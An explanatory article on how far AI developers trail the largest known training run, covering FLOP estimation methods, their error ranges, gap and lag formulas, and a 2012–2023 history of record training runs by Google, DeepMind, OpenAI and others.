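# How far AI developers trail the largest training run: training-compute gaps between leading and following labs

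## What does it mean to trail in training compute?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers train a large model by running a program on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The model's training compute is the total arithmetic the chips perform. Training compute differs widely between developers, and the largest runs have grown several-fold a year for more than a decade. A developer trails in training compute when its own largest run is smaller than the largest that outsiders know of. Analysts express the gap as a ratio or a span of time. The choice matters because a single new record can multiply the ratio by five without changing the time.

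### What a training run is, and how to count its size

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as repeatedly exposing the model to data and adjusting its parameters in response. A language model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more likely. A training run is this whole process, from the first adjustment to the finished model.

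Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition. One such step on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in the run. For an ordinary language model the total follows from the number of parameters and the amount of text. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page by a nonprofit institute that keeps a public database of AI models, gives the usual rule: six FLOP for each parameter and each token. Two of the six produce the prediction, and the other four go into working out how the parameter should change. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which people in the field write as 6e24. (Some models activate only part of their parameters for each token, and then only the active part counts.)

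FLOP measure an amount of computation, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9e20 FLOP in a week. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. A single A100 running at full speed would need about 50,000 years to do that much computation.

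Operations are a better measure of training compute than chips or dollars, because chips change with each hardware generation and prices change too. Parameter count alone is also inadequate, because it leaves out how much data the developer used. The total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) reflects both model size and data, and, as Heim and Koessler point out, a developer can estimate it before the run begins. It is still a crude measure. Epoch AI, for instance, counts an operation on 16-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although the two need different amounts of hardware.

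The figure for a final run also leaves out the earlier experiments and failed attempts, which use most of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute went into the final runs of released models. Later fine-tuning has been a smaller omission. In May 2024, Heim and Koessler put it at around 1% of the main run's compute in most cases and 14% in the largest case they knew of. That was before the first reasoning models, which depend more heavily on fine-tuning, so its share may have grown since.

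### Why developers keep enlarging their runs

Scaling laws are regular relationships between training compute, model size, data and the error in a model's predictions. Researchers found them by training models of many sizes. A developer can use them to estimate from small runs what a large run will achieve before paying for it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) traces the compute-centred outlook of some leading labs partly to the discovery of these laws.

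In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated how much of the improvement in language models comes from larger training runs, using data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer, and treated whatever those three could not explain as particular to the model. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with an improvement that would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Among the highest-scoring models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The best model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while technical advances shared across the field had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

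Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lower share, crediting scale with about two-thirds of the gains in language models over a decade. The two estimates come from different methods, and the newer one is based on a single benchmark and a sample that ends half a year after the first reasoning models. But scale accounts for most of the gains in both, and Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers without access to superior compute are likely to fall behind at the frontier. Below the frontier, they find much more room for clever technique.

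Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x). At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and it has increased roughly 10,000-fold in all. Training runs that once set records therefore soon become routine. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one data center could repeat the run behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, more than twenty times a month.

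For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI found that growth in training compute came from more chips per run (rising about 1.7x a year), longer runs (1.5x) and faster chips (1.4x). Runs cannot keep getting longer forever, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if they stop lengthening, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

A more immediate reason for caution about the 5x figure is that, since mid-2025, the leading labs have published too little about their newest runs for anyone to compare them directly. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and on trend a run five times its size should have followed within a year, but outsiders cannot tell whether one did.

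### Three meanings of "frontier"

Writers on AI use "frontier" in at least three senses, and a developer can be at the frontier in one sense while trailing in another.

A developer's gap is sometimes measured against the single largest training run to date. This is a natural yardstick because it is one number at one date, but a single unusual run can distort it. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from DeepMind, used most of their training compute to simulate games. When Epoch AI included them in its 2024 analysis of the largest models in all fields of AI, its estimate of growth in training compute since about 2018 fell from 4.2x to 3.3x a year.

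To measure trends, Epoch AI prefers to track a group of the largest models rather than only the record holder. Its *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The exact cut-off makes little difference to the long-run trend. Epoch AI tried every group size from five to twenty on data from 2010 to May 2024, and the growth rate stayed between about 5.2x and 5.4x a year. Using only the largest model can change the result more. For language models from outside China, Epoch AI found growth of 4.8x a year with the ten largest and 4.2x with only the largest (data to January 2025). A model in the top ten is also not necessarily close to the record. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts a model as near the largest run if it used more than 10% of that run's compute.

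The third meaning is the most capable model. Epoch AI refers to the frontier of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The most capable model need not come from the largest training run. Grok 4 held the compute record, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and that some observers suspected it lacked algorithmic improvements that other labs had made.

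### Three ways to state a gap

The simplest measure is the gap factor, the size of the largest known run divided by the size of a given developer's largest run at the same date:

G = C(record) / C(developer)

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) expresses each company's gap as the ratio of the compute used in the record training run to that used in the company's largest publicly announced run. A factor of 10 means that, as far as outsiders know, the developer has never trained a model with more than a tenth of the record compute. Both compute figures are usually estimates, and their errors carry over into the ratio.

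A ratio does not tell a reader how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. The look-back lag does:

look-back lag = today's date − the date when the record first reached C(developer)

It needs no assumption about growth, only a dated list of records. The growth-implied lag dispenses with the list and converts the gap factor into time at the frontier's current yearly growth factor, g:

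growth-implied lag = ln(G) / ln(g)

The formula gives the number of years it takes to grow by a factor of G at rate g. At 5x a year, a tenfold gap equals ln(10) / ln(5) = 2.303 / 1.609 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. At 4x it is about 20 months, and at 6x about 15. Uncertainty in the growth rate alone therefore changes the result by nearly five months.

The two lags can differ because records grow in jumps. They would be equal if records grew along a smooth curve. Suppose a leader completes runs of 2e25 FLOP in month 0, 1e26 in month 12 and 5e26 in month 24, growing 5x a year, while a follower completes a single run of 5e25 in month 18.

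| Month | Record (FLOP) | Gap factor | Look-back lag | Growth-implied lag at 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1e26 | 2 | 6 months | 5 months |
| 23 | 1e26 | 2 | 11 months | 5 months |
| 24 | 5e26 | 10 | 12 months | 17 months |
| 30 | 5e26 | 10 | 18 months | 17 months |

Between months 23 and 24, the follower does nothing and its gap factor rises from 2 to 10. The look-back lag hardly changes over that month, but it grows by a month for every month the follower stands still, even if the leader does too. Anyone quoting a gap should therefore give its date and the measure used. A gap factor taken the week after a record-breaking release will be much larger than one taken the week before.

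Neither lag predicts when the follower will catch up. The time the follower needs to reach the leader's present size depends on the follower's own growth rate. It equals the logarithm of the compute ratio between them divided by the logarithm of the follower's annual growth factor. In January 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest Chinese language models, whose training compute was growing 2.9x a year, would take about two years to reach the level where the trend for the rest of the world already stood. Two years of growth at that rate is a factor of about 8. The rest of the world, growing 4.8x a year, would cover the same gap in about 16 months, and would have passed that level by the time the Chinese models reached it.

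### How a gap moves

If the leader's largest run grows by a factor of a each year and the follower's by a factor of b, dividing one by the other gives the gap after t years:

G(t) = G(0) × (a / b)^t

If the leader's training compute grows 5x a year and the follower's grows 3x, a sixfold gap becomes tenfold after one year (6 × 5/3 = 10) and nearly 17-fold after two. At the growth rates Epoch AI found for China and the rest of the world, a gap would double about every 16 or 17 months.

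Steady growth closes a compute gap slowly. If a follower starts with a tenth of the leader's training compute and grows 7x a year while the leader grows 5x, it needs almost seven years to catch up. To catch up in two years, it would have to grow nearly 16x a year.

When the leader's and follower's training compute grow at the same rate, the ratio between them and the growth-implied lag stay constant, but the absolute difference grows at that same rate. For example, if a leader at 1e26 FLOP and a follower at 1e25 FLOP both grow 5x a year, the difference rises from 9e25 FLOP to about 1.1e28 FLOP in three years, a 125-fold increase. The ratio is the better guide to capability, because scaling laws relate performance to multiples of compute. The absolute difference matters to a follower that has to pay for the missing operations.

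A growing compute ratio between leader and follower need not mean a growing difference in performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that large investors extend their performance lead by scaling up faster than anyone else. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares a developer with a fixed budget of $1,000 to one whose compute grows 3.6x a year. In that model, the leader's advantage in training loss (the error in prediction) first widens and then shrinks, because each further multiple of compute reduces loss by less. The two papers are compatible for the early years, but it is hard to say how long those years last. A small difference in loss may still separate a model that can do a useful task from one that cannot.

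Forecasters follow these gaps because compute is, in Epoch AI's judgement, the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities, so a gap gives a first indication of how soon a rival could train a comparable model. Policymakers have a more direct reason to follow them, since some laws set compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 1e25 FLOP. If every developer's training compute grows 5x a year, one that trails by a factor of 10 will pass that threshold about 17 months after the leader.

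## How is the size of an undisclosed training run estimated, and how wrong can a gap be?

Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training compute, so both numbers in a gap factor are usually outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes took at least 1e25 FLOP to train. In mid-2025 the list had 33 entries. Epoch AI rated nine of the estimates high-precision, and none of those nine were for models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Eight entries had no figure, only a judgement that the run had probably passed the threshold.

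Outsiders can estimate the compute used in an undisclosed training run in five ways, and they rely on the weaker methods as a developer discloses less. A sevenfold gap between two labs can disappear if an analyst switches methods.

### Published totals and operation counts

The best source is a total published by the developer. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023), a small American company's announcement of a chatbot model, reports a run of about 1e25 FLOP on 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Outsiders can roughly check this figure against the chips' speed. An H100 performs up to 9.89e14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 5,000 of them working at 30–50% of that speed would need 47 to 78 days. Inflection AI used 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process up to twice as fast, so the run could have been shorter. The claim is plausible either way, though the figure is rounded to a power of ten.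 The company had a reason not to round up, because the announcement called the model the best in the world for its compute class.

A statement that compares one model with another is weaker evidence, because any error in the reference figure carries over. Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4e24 FLOP if Epoch AI's figure of 2.1e25 for GPT-4 is right. Epoch AI instead recorded 1e25 for Inflection-2.5, reasoning that it outperformed Inflection-2 on a range of tests and so had probably used at least as much compute as that model.

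If the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training text, anyone can count the operations with the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13 = 3.8e25 FLOP

Epoch AI prefers this count to any estimate from hardware because it doesn't require guessing how much of the chips' capacity was used. The main error to avoid is including a model's inactive parameters. If only an eighth are active for each token, the total will be eight times too large. An estimate based on a published plan can also be wrong if the finished run differs. Epoch AI used this method to estimate 5.2e25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth while the model was still in training, and marked the figure as preliminary.

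### Chips and time

When the developer keeps the model's size secret, analysts turn to the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, who described both the counting method and the hardware method, recommended assuming 30% for language models. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical range for large runs. The evidence for these percentages is thin. When Epoch AI broke down the growth of training compute into its causes, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed only 15–35% for two Chinese developers because the H800 chip has slower memory and links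 to other chips than the H100.

OpenAI has kept the architecture of GPT-4 closed, as Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, noted, so outsiders estimate its compute from hardware. The run took 90 to 100 days according to Lee. An unconfirmed figure that many analysts repeat is 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak of 3.12e14 operations a second. At 33% utilisation and 95 days (8.2 million seconds), the formula gives

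25,000 × 3.12e14 × 0.33 × 8.2e6 = 2.1e25 FLOP

which matches Epoch AI's estimate. With 30% and 90 days the result is 1.8e25, and with 50% and 100 days it is 3.4e25. So even if the chip count is right, the answer can move by a factor of almost two, and the chip count is itself hearsay.

Estimates can also be wrong because a chip's peak speed depends on the numerical precision used. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a small medical model. Its developers reported training it on one chip for one week but did not report the precision, which leaves a fourfold uncertainty in the compute estimate.

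The hardware behind xAI's models is better known because Elon Musk, who heads the company, has talked about it. Tom's Hardware reported him saying that pre-training (the main phase, on large amounts of text) for Grok-3 took ten times the compute of Grok-2, on 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts Grok-2 at 3.0e25 FLOP, which would put Grok-3 at 3e26. Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok-3, which draws on training time and available hardware as well as the company's statements, is about 50% higher, at 4.6e26. Epoch AI still classes this estimate as high-precision, which is accurate by the standards of the field.

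The evidence is weaker for Grok 4, the largest known run. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours, by starting from Grok-3 and assuming how far xAI had scaled up, and warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. If the chips ran at 30–50% of their 16-bit peak, the run used between 2.6e26 and 4.4e26 FLOP. The usual figure of 5e26 would require 57%. xAI may have achieved unusually high utilisation or done part of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, but the usual figure, against which every other developer is measured, could also be too high by half or more.

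### Dividing cost by the price of a chip-hour

Sometimes only the cost of a training run is known. Dividing that cost by the hourly price of a chip gives chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts into training compute. Epoch AI used this method for Mistral Large, a model from the French developer Mistral. From the known training cost and the rates of Scaleway, a cloud provider, it estimated 1.1e25 FLOP.

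Estimating compute from cost adds two unknowns, the price the developer actually paid for computing and what the stated sum covers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". If that meant exactly $40 million, the money would buy between 1.4e25 and 4.7e25 FLOP at $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour (the range that Denain and Wu use) and 30–50% utilisation. If it could mean $20 million to $60 million, the range widens to between 7e24 and 7e25, a factor of ten. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which Anthropic gave a similarly rough cost, is almost as wide, at 1.1e25 to 1.0e26.

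Dividing a developer's actual training budget by public cloud prices tends to underestimate the compute it bought, because large developers own their chips or negotiate private rates. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) calculated the cost of large runs both from public cloud prices and from the price of the hardware spread over its useful life. Cloud prices gave costs about twice as high on average. Converting between cost and compute is also imprecise. Cottier and colleagues consider their cost estimates accurate only within a factor of three to four for models trained on graphics processors such as Nvidia's, and within a factor of five for models trained on Google's own chips.

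Ranking two developers by cost can reverse their order by compute. The second method puts the cost of GPT-4 at $40 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million, but Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra used 2.4 times as much compute. Google's compute is cheaper partly because it makes its own chips and avoids Nvidia's margin.

If a "training budget" reported in the press includes experiments, it could be four to ten times what the final run cost. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for 22.6% of research and development compute spending at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, in line with the share of about a tenth at OpenAI.

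### Working backwards from test scores

For many models from the leading labs, none of these clues is available. Analysts then use benchmark imputation, which means estimating a model's training compute from its benchmark scores.

Epoch AI began by collecting scores on tests such as MMLU and GPQA, both for models of known training compute and for those it wanted to estimate. For each test it fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that relates score to compute. Scores stay low for small models, rise steeply through a middle range and flatten as they approach the maximum. In its simplest form the curve is

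score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(ln C − m)))

where C is training compute, m is the logarithm of the compute at which a model scores 50%, and k sets the steepness. Turning the equation round gives the compute that corresponds to an observed score:

ln C = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score))

Each test gives a separate estimate of training compute, and Epoch AI takes the median. If three tests gave 1e25, 3e25 and 2e26 FLOP, the final estimate would be 3e25 FLOP. Using the median limits the influence of nearly saturated tests, which give less reliable estimates. On the curve above, a change of one percentage point shifts the inferred logarithm of compute about five times as much at a score of 95% as at 50%.

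Developers learn to get more from the same compute, so a curve fitted to old reference models will overestimate the compute used to train new ones. Epoch AI therefore used only reference models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. For the same reason, it did not impute a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models it was estimating.

In a leave-one-out test of the method, Epoch AI removed a model of known compute from the data, fitted the curves without it and estimated its compute. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was fairly close, at 2.6e25 FLOP against a true 3.8e25, but the estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was almost five times too high, at 4.6e24 against a true 1.0e24. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

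That average comes from only seven comparisons, two of which concern the same Llama model. Five of the seven estimates were too high, including all three for Chinese models. There are too few models to establish a pattern, but because the method infers compute from benchmark scores, it can overestimate the compute of a developer that gets good scores from little compute. This can make a gap look much smaller than it is. Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V2, but the ratio between their imputed figures is less than 6.

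GPT-4.5 provides a further check, on the kind of secretive developer for which the method is needed. Imputing its training compute from test scores gave 6.4e25 FLOP. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated from satellite images and other evidence that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilisation that is 1.1e26 to 4.9e26 FLOP, or 1.7 to 7.7 times the imputed value. GPT-4.5 trailed Grok-3 sevenfold according to the imputed value, but somewhere between fourfold and not at all according to the hardware estimate. The hardware estimate deserves more weight here because Epoch AI considered the evidence on GPT-4.5's cluster and training duration better than the evidence on its FLOP.

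For some models, even imputation does not work. Epoch AI estimated Claude Opus 4's training compute at 1.5e26 FLOP through a series of comparisons with other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably used about as much compute as GPT-4, Sonnet 4 may have been a scaled-up version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Opus 4 is larger than Sonnet 4. Epoch AI labels the estimate speculative and gives a probable range of 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP.

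### From two uncertain estimates to one gap

The errors in the two estimates behind a gap factor are multiples, so they combine on a logarithmic scale. If the leader's figure is typically off by a factor of f₁, the follower's by f₂, and the errors are independent, then the typical error of the ratio is

f(gap) = exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)²))

If two training-compute estimates are each typically off by a factor of 2.2, and their errors are independent, the ratio between them is typically off by a factor of about 3 (ln 2.2 ≈ 0.79, √(0.79² + 0.79²) ≈ 1.12, and e^1.12 ≈ 3).

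A measured gap of 2 could easily be a true gap of 6, or the supposed follower could have used 1.5 times as much compute as the leader. A gap of 2, or a smaller one such as 1.3, therefore cannot be distinguished from parity. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale and 2.2x is one standard deviation, about nine in ten measured ratios fall within a factor of 6 of the truth. On that assumption, a measured gap has to exceed 6 before it is safe to conclude that the supposed leader trained the larger model.

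Estimation errors also affect time lags. If training compute grows 5x a year, a threefold error in the gap factor changes the growth-implied lag by about eight months. The look-back lag is less affected when the dated list of records is accurate, because only the follower's figure is then in doubt. An error of 2.2x in that figure shifts the lag by about six months.

However, two estimates can share errors, which cancel in their ratio. Suppose an analyst assumes 40% utilisation for two runs that both achieved 30%. Both totals are a third too high, but their ratio is correct. Denain and Wu's cost simulation applies the same utilisation rate and chip price to every model within a trial, on the grounds that the market largely determines both. If two estimates each have a typical error of 2.2x and their errors have a correlation of one half, the typical error of their ratio is also only 2.2x.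 It is therefore safer to compare two estimates made with the same method than to divide, for example, an operation count for Meta by an imputed figure for Anthropic, because any bias in the weaker method then carries over in full to the estimated gap.

Using several methods on the same model also reduces the error. Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 FLOP, combines imputation with what is known about Google's hardware. Averaging two independent estimates that are each typically off by 2.2x reduces the typical error to about 1.75x.

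### How to read the confidence labels

Epoch AI gives each record in its database a confidence label. "Confident" means that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. These are 90% intervals, so about one true value in ten should fall outside its range. The numerical definition dates from June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

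The labels greatly affect how uncertain a gap is. The table below applies the formula for combined errors to pairs of records and shows the range in which the true gap could lie when the measured gap is 5.

| Labels of the two records | 90% range of error in the gap | A measured gap of 5 could be |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and Confident | 4.7x either way | 1.1 to 24 |
| Confident and Likely | 13x either way | 0.4 to 64 |
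| Likely and Likely | 26x either way | 0.2 to 130 |
| Speculative and Speculative | 128x either way | 0.04 to 640 |

Epoch AI's confidence labels are better read as upper limits on the error in a compute estimate. At those limits, only a pair of Confident records could establish a fivefold gap, and then barely. The actual error can be smaller because each record has one label for its training compute, parameter count and dataset size together, set by whichever recorded value is least certain. A model can have a poor label because its parameter count is doubtful, even if its compute is fairly well known. The Confident band is also far too wide for a model such as Llama 3.1 405B, whose compute can be calculated from published numbers.

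Epoch AI's confidence labels describe the uncertainty in an estimate only loosely. Its documentation, for example, cites GPT-4 as a Speculative record because the estimate rests on secondhand reports. Taken literally, that label allows anything from 7e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP, a much wider range than reasonable guesses about the number of chips and days of training would give. The list of models above 1e25 FLOP, which uses the terms "high-precision", "low-precision" and "speculative", places GPT-4 in the middle category. The labels are therefore useful only for screening out the weakest estimates, and judging the size of a particular gap requires checking how Epoch AI obtained each figure.

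### Runs that outsiders never see

The errors discussed so far concern runs that outsiders know about. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 confirmed models above 1e23 FLOP and another 86 that might qualify but lacked confirmed training details. Counting the unconfirmed models moved Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba up the ranking of developers by number of large models. The team searched test leaderboards, the model repository Hugging Face and the web, using 15 languages besides English, and found many models it hadn't known about in Chinese-language media. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that labs may also train large models without announcing them, and that nobody knows how many.

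Missing a secret run by the leader makes the record too low and every follower's gap too small, while missing one by a follower makes that follower's gap too large. Followers' runs are probably more likely to be missed. In its projections of model counts, Epoch AI notes that models far below the frontier are less likely to be publicly documented or to meet its inclusion criteria. The record also has a smaller upward bias, because it is the highest of several uncertain estimates and the highest tends to be an overestimate.

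Gaps measured in time are especially unreliable when a lab stops publishing, because its look-back lag then grows exactly as if it had stopped training. A chart that shows most leading labs falling behind xAI since mid-2025 may only reflect that those labs disclose less.

Release dates distort the timing even for models that come out. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 from about May to September 2024, but OpenAI didn't release it until February 2025. If a rival releases its models a month after training and OpenAI waits five months, OpenAI will appear four months further behind than it is. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asks developers to report their compute consistently, which would remove most of these problems, but the largest labs have been reporting less.

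### Compute spent after pre-training

The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, when applied to the pre-training text, leaves out the compute used in post-training. Post-training increasingly includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI's database records the compute for later fine-tuning in a separate column.

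Leaving out post-training compute mattered little until about September 2024, when its share began to rise with the arrival of reasoning models, which learn to work through problems at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) includes an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that began at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and a count of pre-training alone would then miss half the total. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training had added between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute, a wide range because outsiders know little about it.

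The hardware method can in principle include reinforcement learning, but utilisation becomes harder to guess. The model spends much of the run generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently than ordinary training. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. Switching between these ranges changes the result by a factor of two or more.

Imputing training compute from benchmark scores does not work for reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates, with many caveats about limited data, that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. If so, a curve fitted to non-reasoning models would overestimate a reasoning model's pre-training compute about tenfold. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks although it very likely used less training compute, so test scores would have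 put the two runs in the wrong order. For this reason, Epoch AI does not impute compute for reasoning models. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so the method is of little use for estimating the newest runs.

Even if labs disclosed their training compute fully and honestly, their totals might not be comparable, because labs could define training compute differently. For example, a developer can use a large model to write training text for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the compute that went into the larger one, but does not settle the question.

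### When the answer is already in the estimate

Imputed figures also assume that benchmark scores and compute are correlated, a limitation that better benchmark data would not remove. If an analyst infers a model's compute from its scores and then plots those scores against the inferred compute, the point will fall close to the curve because the curve was used to produce it. Epoch AI therefore advises leaving imputed values out of any study of how compute relates to performance, and its database records the estimation method so that users can filter them out.

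The same circularity affects gaps, because an imputed gap is a difference in test scores converted to FLOP. Suppose one lab matches another's scores with a third of the compute because its researchers are better. Imputation would assign the same training compute to both labs' models, so the first lab's greater efficiency would not show. Any claim that a lab has kept up despite training with less compute therefore needs an estimate based on operation counts, hardware or cost.

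Estimates based on the amount of hardware a lab owns have a similar problem. Epoch AI placed GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Pro and the video model Veo 2 above 1e25 FLOP partly because OpenAI and Google had the chips for runs of that size. That is a sensible inference about a single model, but such estimates cannot be used as evidence that the labs with the most chips train the largest models, because they partly assume it.

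## Who led and who trailed between 2012 and 2023?

Google's AI teams did most of the record-setting training runs of the 2010s. OpenAI, founded in 2015, caught up with them around 2020 and took a clear lead in March 2023 with GPT-4, at about 2e25 FLOP. Meta and Baidu were much further behind by then, although Baidu had been level with the leaders fifteen months earlier.

The main study of the period is *Who is leading in AI?*, which Cottier and colleagues published in November 2023. They selected the ten companies with the largest publicly announced training runs as of 1 June 2023 and traced how the size of each company's largest run had changed over time. They counted DeepMind, a London laboratory with the same parent company as Google, separately from Google's other AI teams because it had long operated with considerable independence.

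Their compute figures came from Epoch AI's database, which has since changed. The current table of models, with entries up to September 2025, supports most of their findings but differs on the years 2017 to 2020 and on how consistently Meta trailed.

### Record runs from 2012 to GPT-4

In 2012, the largest known training run was still that of a 2007 Google language model, which used 1.4e18 FLOP. AlexNet, the University of Toronto image-recognition model that drew wide attention to neural networks that year, used a third as much compute. The runs below then set new records, according to Epoch AI's current estimates.

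| Date | Model | Task | Developer | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2013 | DistBelief NNLM | Language | Google | 2.6e18 |
| Jun 2014 | SPPNet | Images | Microsoft and two Chinese universities | 3.4e18 |
| Sep 2014 | Seq2Seq LSTM | Translation | Google | 5.6e19 |
| Dec 2014 | SNM-skip | Language | Google | 3.0e20 |
| Oct 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | Go | DeepMind | 3.8e20 |
| Jan 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | Go | DeepMind | 1.9e21 |
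| Sep 2016 | GNMT | Translation | Google | 6.6e21 |
| May 2018 | ResNeXt-101 32x48d | Images | Facebook (now Meta) | 8.7e21 |
| Sep 2019 | Megatron-BERT | Language | Nvidia | 2.2e22 |
| Oct 2019 | AlphaStar | StarCraft II | DeepMind | 1.1e23 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Language | OpenAI | 3.1e23 |
| Aug 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | Language | AI21 Labs | 3.7e23 |
| Oct 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Language | Microsoft and Nvidia | 8.6e23 |
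| Dec 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Language | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | 1.0e24 |
| Apr 2022 | PaLM | Language | Google | 2.5e24 |
| Jun 2022 | Minerva | Mathematics | Google | 2.7e24 |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | Language and images | OpenAI | 2.1e25 |

The table omits records that lasted a week or less. It also omits FLAN, a Google language model from September 2021, because Epoch AI's figure of 2.0e24 FLOP looks too high. FLAN is a fine-tuned version of a model from the LaMDA family, and Epoch AI lists LaMDA, which has the same number of parameters, at 3.6e23 FLOP.

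Google or DeepMind set every record from September 2014 to May 2018, which fits the finding of Cottier and colleagues that Google's labs led for much of the 2010s. The record after that depends on how much compute is attributed to AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues described them as the first runs above 1e23 FLOP and more than ten times as large as any earlier model. Epoch AI's current table lists them at 3.4e20 and 6.5e20 FLOP, less than AlphaGo Lee. The older estimates, unlike the current ones, probably included the compute used to simulate the games that produced the training data.

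Cottier and colleagues, using older figures, report that DeepMind held a very large lead from 2017 until OpenAI drew level in 2020 with GPT-3. On the current figures, no lab had a large lead in those years. Facebook, Nvidia and DeepMind each held the record for a time, and GPT-3 then used 2.8 times as much compute as the previous record holder. Both sets of figures put OpenAI at the frontier by May 2020.

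OpenAI kept the record for over a year, and then it changed hands four times in eight months. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, passed GPT-3 by a small margin in August 2021. Microsoft and Nvidia followed with a joint run, then Baidu, then Google. Some of these margins are too small to mean much. Baidu's run exceeded Microsoft and Nvidia's by 16%, far less than the likely error in either estimate. But at least five developers could train a model of roughly record size at that time.

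GPT-4 ended that crowded period. It took about eight times as much compute as the previous record holder, Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematics. The jump was large but in line with the longer trend. GPT-4's training compute falls between the 1e25 and 3e25 FLOP that Epoch AI projected for March 2023 by extrapolating from GPT-3 at growth rates of 4x and 5x a year.

### Whether to count Google as one developer or two

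Google had two large AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, until it merged them into Google DeepMind in April 2023. An analyst who compares developers over the whole period has to decide whether to count the two groups as one developer or two before the merger.

Cottier and colleagues counted DeepMind separately from the rest of Google, so the leader in late 2017 depends on which AlphaGo estimates are right. DeepMind was more than 15 times ahead of the rest of Google on the older estimates but 3.5 times behind it on the current ones. If the two count as one developer, Google led at the end of 2017 on both sets of estimates.

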